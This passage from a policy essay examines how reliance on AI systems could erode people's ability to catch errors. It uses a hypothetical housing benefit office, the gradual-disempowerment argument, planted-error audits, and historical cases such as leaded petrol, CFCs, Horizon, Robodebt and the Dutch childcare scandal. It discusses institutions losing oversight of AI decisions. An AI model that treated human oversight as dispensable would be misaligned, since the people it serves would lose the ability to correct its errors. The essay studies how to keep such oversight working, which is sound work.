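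The ratings are also open to some doubt. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, that measure would count "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". An independent body might be better placed than Anthropic to rate Anthropic's product.

The study's biggest limitation for this purpose is that it measures individuals. A caseworker who approves every draft has not formed a delusion or asked a chatbot for moral guidance, so the housing office might score close to zero. Sharma and colleagues do suggest how the harm could spread through the economy. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI alone, and the harm could spread if those teams win while their work drifts away from what their human members value.

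Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. These would track the problem more directly, but the data would be hard to collect. An organisation could report that fraction as zero if a person signed every decision, even without reading it.

### Measuring whether people can still catch errors

The housing office could measure its staff's ability directly. The share of AI drafts that caseworkers overturn depends on both how often the system is wrong and how often staff notice, so it doesn't measure their ability alone. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 10,000 drafts.

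| Situation | Wrong drafts | Share that staff catch | Drafts overturned | Errors that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 500 | 80% | 400 (4%) | 100 |
| Year 6, staff have lost skills | 500 | 20% | 100 (1%) | 400 |
| Year 6, the system has improved | 125 | 80% | 100 (1%) | 25 |

Staff overturn 1% of drafts in both versions of year 6, so a minister who saw only that number could not tell whether errors had quadrupled or fallen by three quarters.

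An inspector could test whether caseworkers have kept their skills by adding 200 drafts with known mistakes to their normal work and removing them before anyone was paid. Staff who had kept their skills would catch about 160, and staff who had lost them would catch about 40. The inspector could repeat the test every year and in other offices. The inspector could also ask staff to decide some difficult claims without the system, to see whether the office could manage if it had to switch the system off.

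Both tests take staff time, and caseworkers might learn to recognise the planted drafts. Managers also have little reason to publish a result that makes their office look bad, so a government would probably have to require the tests. But officials may not require them until they already believe there is a problem to measure.

### Does slow change give institutions time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects on society will arrive over decades, even if its technical abilities improve quickly. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and people then have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings and changed how they organised work.

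They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators insist on safety. They also think that people will stay in control, and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. If they are right, institutions will have time to notice problems and correct them, and drastic measures now could do more harm than good.

The housing office took ten years to lose its skills, but slow change like this helps only if someone uses the time. If harm in the earlier worked example grew half as fast, the government would act in year 10 instead of year 5, which would give advocates five more years to gather evidence and prepare a proposal. If they did nothing with those years, the government would act at the same level of harm but would reach it later.

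Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence also suggests that delegation does not depend on advanced AI. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do and helps decide how to treat them, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably take this as a sign that modern AI spreads slowly in high-stakes areas. But they also say these uses have proliferated, so organisations were handing over parts of important decisions long before chatbots.

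Their example of successful adaptation is the Flash Crash of 2010, a fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new limits on trading. But the crash was sudden and visible, so their response is weak evidence of whether they would have acted on a gradual loss of human control over trading.

The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, acknowledges that institutions can be very slow to reform. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost. The guide presents this slowness as a barrier to adopting AI, but it would also delay a response to AI's harms. The guide also says the original should have been clearer that resilience, its general approach to risk, applies to diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*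 sums up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Promoting diffusion would increase delegation, so resilience would have to keep up.

Other critics question the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with those technologies. Electricity took over physical work and left people to decide what to do with it, whereas the caseworkers have handed over the decision itself. Past experience of adapting to machines may therefore be a poor guide to whether they can adapt to AI.

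The follow-up also calls for much better measurement of how AI is affecting the world now, and it includes a plan to turn tests of AI agents into an early warning system that would show when the technology crosses important thresholds. The planted-error test would add a measure of how well people catch the AI's mistakes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, caseworkers should become skilled supervisors, and the share of errors they catch should stay about the same as the system takes on more of the work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that share should fall, both among caseworkers and in tribunals and audit offices.

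## Slow harms that reached the agenda through measurement

Governments have sometimes acted on a slow harm after somebody measured it. In 1985 American regulators cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol by 90%, and in 1987 countries agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments have done much less about antimicrobial resistance, the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, although scientists have tracked it for decades.

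| Step | Leaded petrol in the US | CFCs and the ozone layer | Antimicrobial resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence | Poisoned factory workers in the 1920s | A chemical hypothesis in 1974 | Alexander Fleming's warning in 1945 |
| Published measurement | A national survey of blood lead, 1976–1980 | Ozone losses over Antarctica, May 1985 | Decades of data on particular microbes and drugs |
| Body with authority to act | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), from 1970 | National governments, which could also agree a treaty | National governments, advised by the World Health Organization (WHO) |
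| Substitute | More refining and other additives | Other propellants and, later, other coolants | New drugs, which microbes can also come to resist |
| Opposition | Oil and additive companies, and other federal departments | CFC producers | Mainly everyday dependence on cheap antibiotics |
| Rule | A first limit in 1973 and the 90% cut in 1985 | A US ban on most aerosol uses in 1978 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987 | A WHO action plan in 2015 that doesn't bind governments |
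| Years from first evidence | About 50 to the first limit, and 60 to the large cut | 4 to the aerosol ban, and 13 to the Protocol | More than 80, with no binding worldwide limit |

### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. Some of the workers who first made the additive were severely poisoned, and some died. These deaths might have become a focusing event, but the industry blamed the workers for carelessness. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the first federal limit on lead in petrol on health grounds, say in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that the oil and lead industries held off regulation for 50 years. The lead industry paid for most research into lead's effects on health, and some researchers needed approval to publish.

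Two changes around 1970 made a limit on lead in petrol possible. Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which gave the new EPA clear authority over fuel additives. Carmakers also turned to catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters. The EPA therefore had to make sure that new cars could get unleaded petrol, regardless of how lead affected people's health.

EPA needed a health argument to limit lead in the petrol sold for older cars, and the evidence was thin. In February 1972 it proposed a limit based on a single equation for estimating blood lead from lead in the air. After critics attacked the equation, Bridbord rebuilt the case on broader evidence, including the lead that children swallowed in dirt and dust near roads. Federal health officials still objected. Some public health experts feared that a campaign against leaded petrol would draw money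 and attention away from lead paint, which caused the most severe poisonings.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, then won a court order giving EPA 30 days to decide, and EPA issued the rule in December 1973. A three-judge panel set it aside in January 1975, but the full court restored it in March 1976.

The most influential measurements came after this first rule. For *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead levels* (1979), Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in children's teeth and compared 58 children who had high levels with 100 who had low levels. The children with more lead scored significantly lower on an intelligence test and on measures of attention and of speech and sound processing. The researchers examined 39 other variables, and none explained the differences.

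The national survey showed how many people were affected by lead. Kathryn Mahaffey, a government scientist, had asked for this large federal health survey to include blood lead. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) found that average blood lead fell by 36.7%, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre, between February 1976 and February 1980, as refiners used less lead. In EPA's own analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) reported that blood lead also rose each summer, when people used more petrol, and estimated that petrol had supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s.

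These results helped to defend the rule. In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review that was widely expected to weaken it, but EPA made it stricter in October 1982. Bridbord and Hanson give much of the credit for preventing a reversal to Joel Schwartz, who analysed the blood data at EPA. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* emphasises public opinion and the refiners themselves. Refiners that had already invested in making unleaded petrol did not want competitors to escape the same expense. The new rule was easier for small refiners to accept because it let them buy lead allowances from others. Both accounts may be right, but the measurements would probably have achieved less if the whole industry had stayed united.

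EPA soon found that the 1982 rule was not working as planned. About 16% of drivers who should have bought unleaded petrol were using leaded, mainly because it was cheaper. In 1982 EPA had predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988, but EPA (1985) raised that forecast to 35.7 billion.

### How EPA priced the harm

EPA then had to decide whether a much stricter limit was worth the cost. Schwartz and colleagues used a model of the refining industry to find the lowest cost of meeting fuel demand under the old limit and under the new one. The difference, $608 million for 1986, was the cost of the rule.

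They estimated that the rule would keep 172,000 children's blood lead below 25 micrograms per decilitre that year. Each child above that level needed on average about $900 of medical care and $2,600 of extra teaching, so the benefit for children would be about $600 million. Lead also corrodes exhausts and fouls spark plugs, so the rule would save $914 million on car maintenance. Lower emissions of other pollutants would add $222 million, and better fuel economy $187 million. The total benefit came to about $1.9 billion, more than three times the cost.

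This total was cautious because Schwartz and colleagues counted no benefits for children whose blood lead would have been below 25 micrograms anyway. New studies linking lead to high blood pressure would have added $5.9 billion, but EPA did not rely on them because other scientists had not had time to review them.

The 172,000 figure also depended on CDC's recent decision to lower the threshold at which doctors should investigate a child's blood lead, from 30 micrograms to 25. Under the old threshold, the rule would have protected only 52,000 children, so the decision more than tripled the official size of the problem without any change in the children's blood lead.

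Albert Nichols, who co-wrote the analysis, believed that it sped up the rule. In *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (EPA Journal, 1985), he pointed out that EPA proposed the change less than two years after finishing the previous one. The same issue describes how the US Army had tested the claim that engines needed lead by running 7,600 vehicles on unleaded petrol for three years. About 0.5% of the engines failed, about the same rate as before.

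Opponents attacked both the rule and the research behind it. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group, says that companies selling the additive tried to reverse the policy in 1978, 1982 and 1985. Bridbord and Hanson describe an unsuccessful campaign, lasting into the early 1990s, to discredit Needleman's findings. Needleman (2008), in *The Case of Deborah Rice*, warned that researchers who find that a valuable product is harmful can expect public attacks and even accusations of misconduct.

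The share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, partly because there was less lead in paint and food.

### CFCs and the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, when the case still rested largely on theory. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants, so the ban was cheap compared with replacing the CFCs in refrigerators.

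In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to cooperate on ozone research but setting no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. It became the first United Nations treaty that every country ratified, according to *30 years of healing the ozone layer* (2017).

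The ozone hole meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare, it revealed a possible harm, and policymakers and the public could learn of it at about the same time. But the ozone losses had built up over several years, above a continent where almost nobody lives. *Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced* suggests that governments acted quickly because the "seemingly sudden" appearance of a hole made a simple and compelling story. Since only the news was sudden, the paper reporting the hole is better described as a substitute focusing event, a publication that draws attention as a disaster would without a new harm having occurred.

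The Vienna Convention came before the paper, so ozone was already on the international agenda when the paper appeared. The hole probably mattered more to the later decision to set binding limits than to getting ozone on the agenda.

Researchers disagree about how long that decision would have taken without the paper. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Protocol would have come five to ten years later. UKRI, the British public research funder to which the Antarctic Survey belongs, has an interest in a high figure. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, argues that NASA, a group at the South Pole or Japanese researchers would soon have found the hole, with a similar effect on the negotiations. RealClimate's account seems more likely, since several groups were already watching the same region. It attributes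 the slow discovery to poor communication between researchers, so some of the evidence existed before anyone who could use it understood it.

### Antimicrobial resistance and climate change

When people use an antibiotic, the bacteria that survive it multiply and spread. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that patients who took too little of it could make microbes resistant. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard) includes antibiotic resistance among its case studies.

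*The challenges experts face during creeping crises*, by Zaman, Rubin and Staupe-Delgado, compares the history of antimicrobial resistance with that of climate change. WHO dealt with resistance mainly through formal, science-led work directed from the top. This made the problem better known and produced solutions based on strong evidence, but it was less successful at getting resistance onto the global political agenda. The United Nations body responsible for climate change worked more informally and with people from many fields. It attracted a broader coalition of advocates, and climate change has stayed on the agenda.

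The comparison suggests that good evidence is not enough unless people outside the expert agency press for action on it. But it covers only two problems, which differ in other ways. The climate body exists because governments had already signed a climate treaty, so climate change was on the agenda before the body began work. Climate change also threatens coastal residents, farmers and energy companies, who all have reasons to organise.

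Reaching the agenda has not been enough to solve climate change either. Discover's *Why the ozone hole prompted global action* reports that Shanklin, looking back on his discovery of the ozone hole, saw it as a clear danger with clear solutions. Governments could ban the propellant in spray cans without changing how people lived. Fossil fuels and antibiotics are much harder to replace.

### What separated success from failure

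Lead paint is the closest comparison for leaded petrol in American policy, because the poison was the same and the same blood tests could detect it. Joel Schwartz (1994) noted that the housing department had made little progress in removing lead paint from homes. He attributed EPA's success with petrol partly to its detailed estimates of benefits, which left opponents arguing about timing instead of cost. Schwartz had helped to write those estimates. Another likely reason for the difference is that EPA could control petrol at the refinery, while removing paint meant work in individual homes and would have cost billions of dollars.

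EPA's analysis supports this explanation. Schwartz and colleagues considered leaving the lead limit alone and inspecting cars to catch drivers who used the wrong fuel. Extending inspections to areas that had none would have cost about $650 million a year, more than reducing the lead at refineries, and would still have missed many offenders.

Taken together, the cases suggest six conditions under which an indicator can lead to a rule:

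- **An independent measurement points to a cause.** Federal surveys linked blood lead to petrol after decades in which the industry had paid for most of the research.
- **There is something to compare it with.** Before refiners cut back on lead, almost every American child had more than 10 micrograms per decilitre, so researchers could not see what lower levels did.
- **Someone has authority to act before proof is complete.** The Clean Air Act let EPA restrict fuel additives if pollution "may be reasonably anticipated to endanger" public health.
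- **A substitute exists, and someone has estimated its cost.** Refiners and CFC producers could offer alternatives, but doctors cannot simply stop using antibiotics.
- **The rule can apply at a manageable number of places.** Refineries met this condition, and homes with lead paint did not.
- **Some of the affected companies benefit from the rule.** The evidence for this comes mainly from the refiners.

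The EPA limited lead in petrol before the national survey, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols before anyone had reported the ozone hole. In both cases, better measurements later helped turn a partial rule into a much stricter one. People who want action on a slow harm may therefore not need a perfect indicator to obtain a modest first rule.

These conditions come from a few famous cases, and successes are easier to find than failures. Suppose governments had collected statistics on 50 slow harms, and five led to a strict rule. Someone who studied only those five would find statistics every time and might conclude that measurement works, without seeing the other 45. Harms that nobody measured would be harder still to find. Even the petrol rule nearly failed. Colleagues at EPA expected Bridbord and Hanson to lose, and one senior official called them sacrificial lambs.

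### Applying the conditions to AI delegation

**Independent measurement.** The planted-error test would measure whether caseworkers at the housing benefit office still catch mistakes. No government routinely runs such a test, and AI companies hold most of the data on how people use their products. This situation resembles lead research before the 1970s. But Mahaffey got national figures on blood lead without creating a new survey, and an audit office could similarly add the test to its existing inspections.

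Researchers would also need evidence that AI caused any decline. Staff might catch a smaller share of errors because of high turnover or a heavier workload. If offices adopted the system in different years, researchers could check whether each office's score fell after its own adoption date. Somebody would still have to decide what score is cause for concern, as CDC did for blood lead.

To measure a slow harm from AI, researchers need something to compare it with, and this condition becomes harder to meet every year. Once every housing office uses AI, there will be no office without it left to study. Past lead exposure can still be measured because lead stays in the body. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (2026) reconstructed exposure going back about a century. But nobody can test in 2036 how well a caseworker decided claims in 2026, so the first round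 of tests matters more than later improvements to the method.

A housing ministry has authority over its own offices, but delegation to AI across the economy falls partly under housing, health, finance and employment regulators. A decline in people's ability to check decisions may not be any regulator's main concern. Responsibility for lead was similarly unclear before 1970.

The office could keep enough trained caseworkers to check the system properly. Suppose this costs $100,000 a year, and each error that reaches a claimant costs $500 to correct. In the earlier example, staff who had lost their skills let through 300 more errors per 10,000 drafts than skilled staff did. If the office handles 10,000 drafts a year, keeping the skills would save $150,000 in corrections, which is more than the $100,000 it would cost.

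If the system improves and makes 125 errors instead of 500, skilled staff would prevent only 75 more errors than unskilled staff, which would save $37,500. An analysis that counted only everyday errors would support letting the skills decline.

The missing benefit is protection against a serious failure. Suppose that each year the system had a 10% chance of a breakdown that cost $1 million because nobody could decide claims without it. Trained staff who could prevent that loss would be worth another $100,000 a year, and the total of $137,500 would again exceed the cost. But the decision now depends on the 10%, which is a guess. An advocate for keeping human skills may have to rely on uncertain benefits like this one, whereas EPA could make its case without its most uncertain benefits.

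AI delegation looks more like lead paint than leaded petrol because the problem would have to be handled in many places. A few suppliers may provide the systems, but people lose skills in thousands of separate offices and firms. A government could make measurement easier by requiring suppliers to build planted-error tests into their software. That would not train caseworkers, so someone would still have to check staffing office by office. These checks would be easier in public offices under one ministry than in private firms.

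**Companies that benefit.** As with the refiners, support might come from companies that would benefit from a rule. A bank or insurer that still pays for trained staff might welcome a rule requiring its competitors, which have cut theirs, to employ them too. Such firms are most useful as allies while there are still many of them. If competition pushes them to cut the same staff, they will have reason to oppose the rule, because they would have to hire and train people again to comply.

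## Automated government decisions whose harm surfaced after years

Blood tests eventually showed how much harm leaded petrol was doing, but nobody kept comparable figures on three government systems that generated false debts: the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the fraud checks on Dutch childcare benefits. In each country, people complained individually for years to an organisation that trusted its own records over their accounts. Governments acted after litigants, journalists and members of parliament put the complaints together.

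None of these systems was modern AI. Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt relied on simple division. These cases still resemble the housing benefit office, because officials stopped checking a computer's judgements about people's money.

### Horizon

Most British post offices are run by postmasters, who work under contract to the Post Office. From September 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon in its branches to record transactions and work out how much money each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the postmaster had to make up the difference.

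The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the software, knew before its launch that bugs could create losses that existed only in the accounts. The Post Office nevertheless insisted that the data were always accurate. It used them to prosecute postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013, and public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

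The Postal Museum's *Post Office Horizon Scandal* reports nearly 1,000 wrongful prosecutions and at least 13 suicides that the inquiry linked to the scandal. Thousands more people repaid losses that had never happened. By June 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

Postmasters complained almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and some MPs took up their cause. But the bugs appeared only occasionally, so each shortfall could look like one person's theft or carelessness. In 2009 postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. By 2016 about 555 people, led by former postmaster Alan Bates, were ready to sue together.

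The High Court gave two main judgments in 2019. The first dealt with the postmasters' contracts. The second, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), dated 16 December, dealt with the Horizon software and found that it contained bugs, errors and defects. Williams writes that the judge accepted the claimants' main contentions "without reservation".

This settled the factual dispute but did not overturn any convictions, because each convicted postmaster still had to appeal. Legal costs and payments to the litigation's funders used up much of the settlement money, as Hyde (2026) explains in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*. A public inquiry began in 2021 and heard evidence from victims in 2022. Courts overturned some convictions, but hundreds remained.

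On 1 January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed the first of four episodes of *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the postmasters' campaign. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the convicted postmasters. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May, less than five months after the first episode. It had quashed 611 convictions by the time of a 2026 parliamentary report described in The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

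The drama served as a substitute focusing event, as the paper on the ozone hole had. Its central facts had been public for years, but it put them before millions of viewers and the ministers accountable to them in the same week, through the stories of named people. Four years of judgments and hearings had not produced a mass exoneration, so the drama probably explains much of the timing of the one that followed.

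It could not have done this alone. Campaigners had the same story in 2009, but none of the advantages that came later. The 2019 judgment meant that ministers could accept the story without first investigating it. An election was due within a year. The remedy was also easy to describe and fairly cheap, since one short Act could clear a known group of people.

The compensation figures also suggest that the earlier publicity missed many victims. The Post Office's main scheme received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and another 12,192 afterwards, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Five in six claimants therefore came forward more than a year after the court found against the software. The data do not separate claims made before the drama from later ones, and some people may have applied because the government began offering a fixed sum.

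### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported to the benefits agency with tax office records. The tax records were annual, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax office records A$20,800 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights as A$800 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$325 a fortnight, and the student receives a bill for A$4,225. The student owes nothing, as a caseworker with the payslips would quickly see.

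Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It affected more than 440,000 people, many of them among the country's poorest, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. In 2017, the agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, one of those affected, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

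The clearest warning came from lawyers at the social services department, who advised in 2014 that the law did not allow income averaging of this kind. In 2015 Mark Withnell, a manager at the agency that ran the scheme, misled the department while officials were preparing a submission to the cabinet. In 2017 Serena Wilson, a senior official at the department, misled the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, when it looked into Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) made the findings about Withnell and Wilson in March 2026, and Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) summarises them.

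The ombudsman, an independent watchdog, examined Robodebt two years after it began, but the scheme continued for another two years. The ombudsman had to rely partly on what officials chose to disclose. An inspector who planted known errors among the housing office's drafts would rely less on officials' disclosures, because the inspector would produce the evidence directly.

In 2019 Gordon Legal, a law firm working with the opposition politician Bill Shorten, finally joined the cases together in a class action. That November the government conceded in a separate court case that its debt claim against one woman, Deanna Amato, was unlawful, and it abandoned the averaging method. The concession had wide consequences because the software had treated everybody the same way, so averaging could not prove anyone else's debt either. The postmasters had a harder task, since a bug in one branch was weak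 evidence about another.

Australia held a royal commission, its most powerful kind of public inquiry, only after Shorten's party won the 2022 election. The commission started work that August and reported on 7 July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had continued the scheme although they knew it was unlawful. The scheme had ended more than three years earlier, but the commission established who had known what and proposed reforms.

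### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, software played a smaller part in the harm. The tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used software to help choose which applications its staff should check for fraud. The authority treated dual nationality as one ground for suspicion and, according to Dutch News (2021), later admitted singling out about 11,000 families on that basis.

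Officials and strict rules also contributed to the harm. From 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had made a mistake on a form or paid too little of their own share of the childcare costs. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that it stopped their benefits without giving reasons. Some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Hundreds of children were taken from their homes.

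Here too there was an internal warning, in 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her memo came to light by chance in October 2020, after questions from Pieter Omtzigt, an MP. Junior officials had suggested in 2019 keeping the memo out of the files, where parliament might ask for it, and their superiors had not objected, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021).

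Omtzigt, Renske Leijten and other MPs worked with journalists and the parents' lawyers to show that the families' cases were connected. A minister resigned over the affair in 2019. The Dutch House of Representatives set up an inquiry in July 2020, which questioned witnesses including the prime minister, Mark Rutte, and published its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), that December.

The committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part (Dutch News, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). When parents appealed to the courts, judges applied the same harsh reading of the law as the tax authority. This is a real case of the problem Kulveit described, in which each institution counts on another to catch the error.

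Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, about four weeks after the report. Resigning was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because an election was due in March and Rutte stayed on as caretaker. He also led the next government.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful accusations begin | About 2000 | 2015 | 2012 |
| Someone inside knows of a fault | Before the launch | 2014, before the launch | 2017 at the latest |
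| Official finding or admission | 2019, after about 19 years | 2019, after 4 years | 2020, after 8 years |
| Largest political response | Mass exoneration in 2024 | Royal commission in 2022 | Government's resignation in 2021 |

### Compensation came before reform

All three governments have paid large sums, but slowly. Britain had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The same announcement set a deadline of 31 July 2027 for applications to the scheme for convicted postmasters.

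In its 2026 report, parliament's Business and Trade Committee found that claimants waited 143 days on average for fixed-sum offers, against a target of 30. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute, but by then had paid nothing towards a bill of about £2 billion.

Australia's total is about A$2.4 billion, mostly cancelled and refunded debts, including an additional A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in September 2025. Nobody faces criminal charges. NACC (2026) found that two of the six people the royal commission referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them for prosecution.

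The Netherlands has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims, out of 69,000 who applied. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that they have received over €40,000 each on average, which implies a total of at least €1.7 billion. About 19,000 had also claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, but only 3,300 of them had been paid by March 2026.

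Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the minister in charge of this work. In September 2026 she warned that the government could miss its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The main foundation handling the claims completes about 300 a month and needs to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

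Rules on how governments may use automated decisions have changed much less. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Postmasters found this nearly impossible to rebut because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence about bugs. Reversing the presumption would be structural reform, since anyone relying on a computer's output would have to show that it was reliable. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the question in 2025 (BCS, 2025). The package that ministers announced in October 2026 covered compensation and older software but did not change the presumption.

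The Post Office still uses a version of Horizon. Williams began his hearings assuming that this version was far more robust than earlier ones, but he wrote in 2025 that this assumption might no longer be wholly justified. The 19 recommendations in his first volume all concern redress, and he left the causes of the scandal to later volumes.

Australia's royal commission went further, making 57 recommendations. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, lists among them a body to monitor the government's use of automated decisions. The same organisation warned that some decisions that could leave people without income were still automated. In March 2026 Chaney, an independent MP, was still calling for stronger regulation. This suggests that the main safeguards were unfinished more than two and a half years after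 the report, though some things may have changed.

Dutch MPs ordered a second, broader inquiry into how the scandal could have happened. The inquiry reported in February 2024 that digital services and budget cuts had left people with less help in completing forms, while tougher fraud laws punished innocent mistakes (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”*, 2024). Rutte had promised in 2021 to overhaul the benefits system. In October 2026, the cabinet sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps, deadlines and support for victims seeking redress (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

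Compensation has a political advantage over reform because it has identifiable claimants. A postmaster with a quashed conviction can ring an MP, hire a lawyer and keep appearing on television until the money arrives. People whom a future system will wrongly accuse don't know it yet, so nobody presses the minister on their behalf. Payments also reduce the pressure for reform, much as the yearly repairs did in the housing office example.

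### Finding the victims of an AI system

In all three scandals, scattered harm became visible when somebody named the victims and told their cases as a single story. Bates and his fellow claimants did this for the postmasters twice, first in court and then, with ITV's help, on television.

But those victims had a reason to look for one another. A postmaster who has taken nothing knows the accusation is false, and a letter demanding A$4,225 is hard to overlook. A claimant underpaid by £15 a week may believe the housing office's letter, so the AI system's victims may never form a campaign group.

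In the earlier example, staff who had lost their skills let 400 wrong decisions through in every 10,000, so somebody else would have to find them. An auditor who picked 500 old decisions at random and had experienced caseworkers decide them again would expect to find about 20 mistakes. The auditor could write to the people affected, and a journalist or an MP could then ask how many others there were. Such an audit costs far less than a royal commission, but it requires caseworkers who can still decide a claim unaided.

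Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon, shows how easily a similar harm can stay hidden. The 2026 committee report raised the "alarming possibility" that Capture had also led to miscarriages of justice. Britain opened a compensation scheme for Capture's victims in October 2025, decades after the software was in use and only after the public had learned from Horizon what such a case looked like. Other harms may remain hidden because nobody has pieced the individual cases together, as people did in the three famous scandals.

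How campaigners tell the story also affects how a government responds. The British drama showed a powerful institution falsely accusing honest people, and the obvious response was to clear their names. If a journalist told the housing office's story as one of claimants cheated by a faulty system, a minister could respond by repaying them and buying a better system. To get a rule on staffing, the journalist would also have to show that nobody left in the office could have caught the mistake.

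## Reports and publications that took the place of a disaster

Books and official reports have sometimes drawn attention to a slow harm as suddenly as a disaster would, much as the ITV drama did for Horizon. A slow harm doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, partly because it isn't sudden and partly because insiders learn of it long before anyone else. A publisher can address both problems by holding back the findings and then releasing them to everyone on the same day.

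The best-known cases suggest that a publication can take the place of a disaster when it contains a number or image that people can repeat and comes from someone they trust. It also helps to have a planned release, organisations ready to use the material, and a proposal that officials could adopt soon.

### The 1964 report on smoking

The US government accepted that smoking causes lung cancer more than six years before its 1964 report on the subject. In June 1957 Surgeon General Leroy Burney, who headed the Public Health Service, declared that the evidence pointed to a causal link, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Americans still smoked more each year until 1963, when consumption peaked at 4,345 cigarettes per adult.

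In 1961 four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a national commission on smoking, saying they wanted a solution that would interfere as little as possible with industry's freedom. The administration agreed the following year, after the Royal College of Physicians in London had published its own study critical of smoking. Luther Terry, who had succeeded Burney as Surgeon General, let both the health organisations and the tobacco industry's lobby group nominate members, and accepted only candidates who had taken no previous stand on tobacco. Several of the ten members he chose were smokers. This selection made it harder to dismiss their findings as the work of campaigners.

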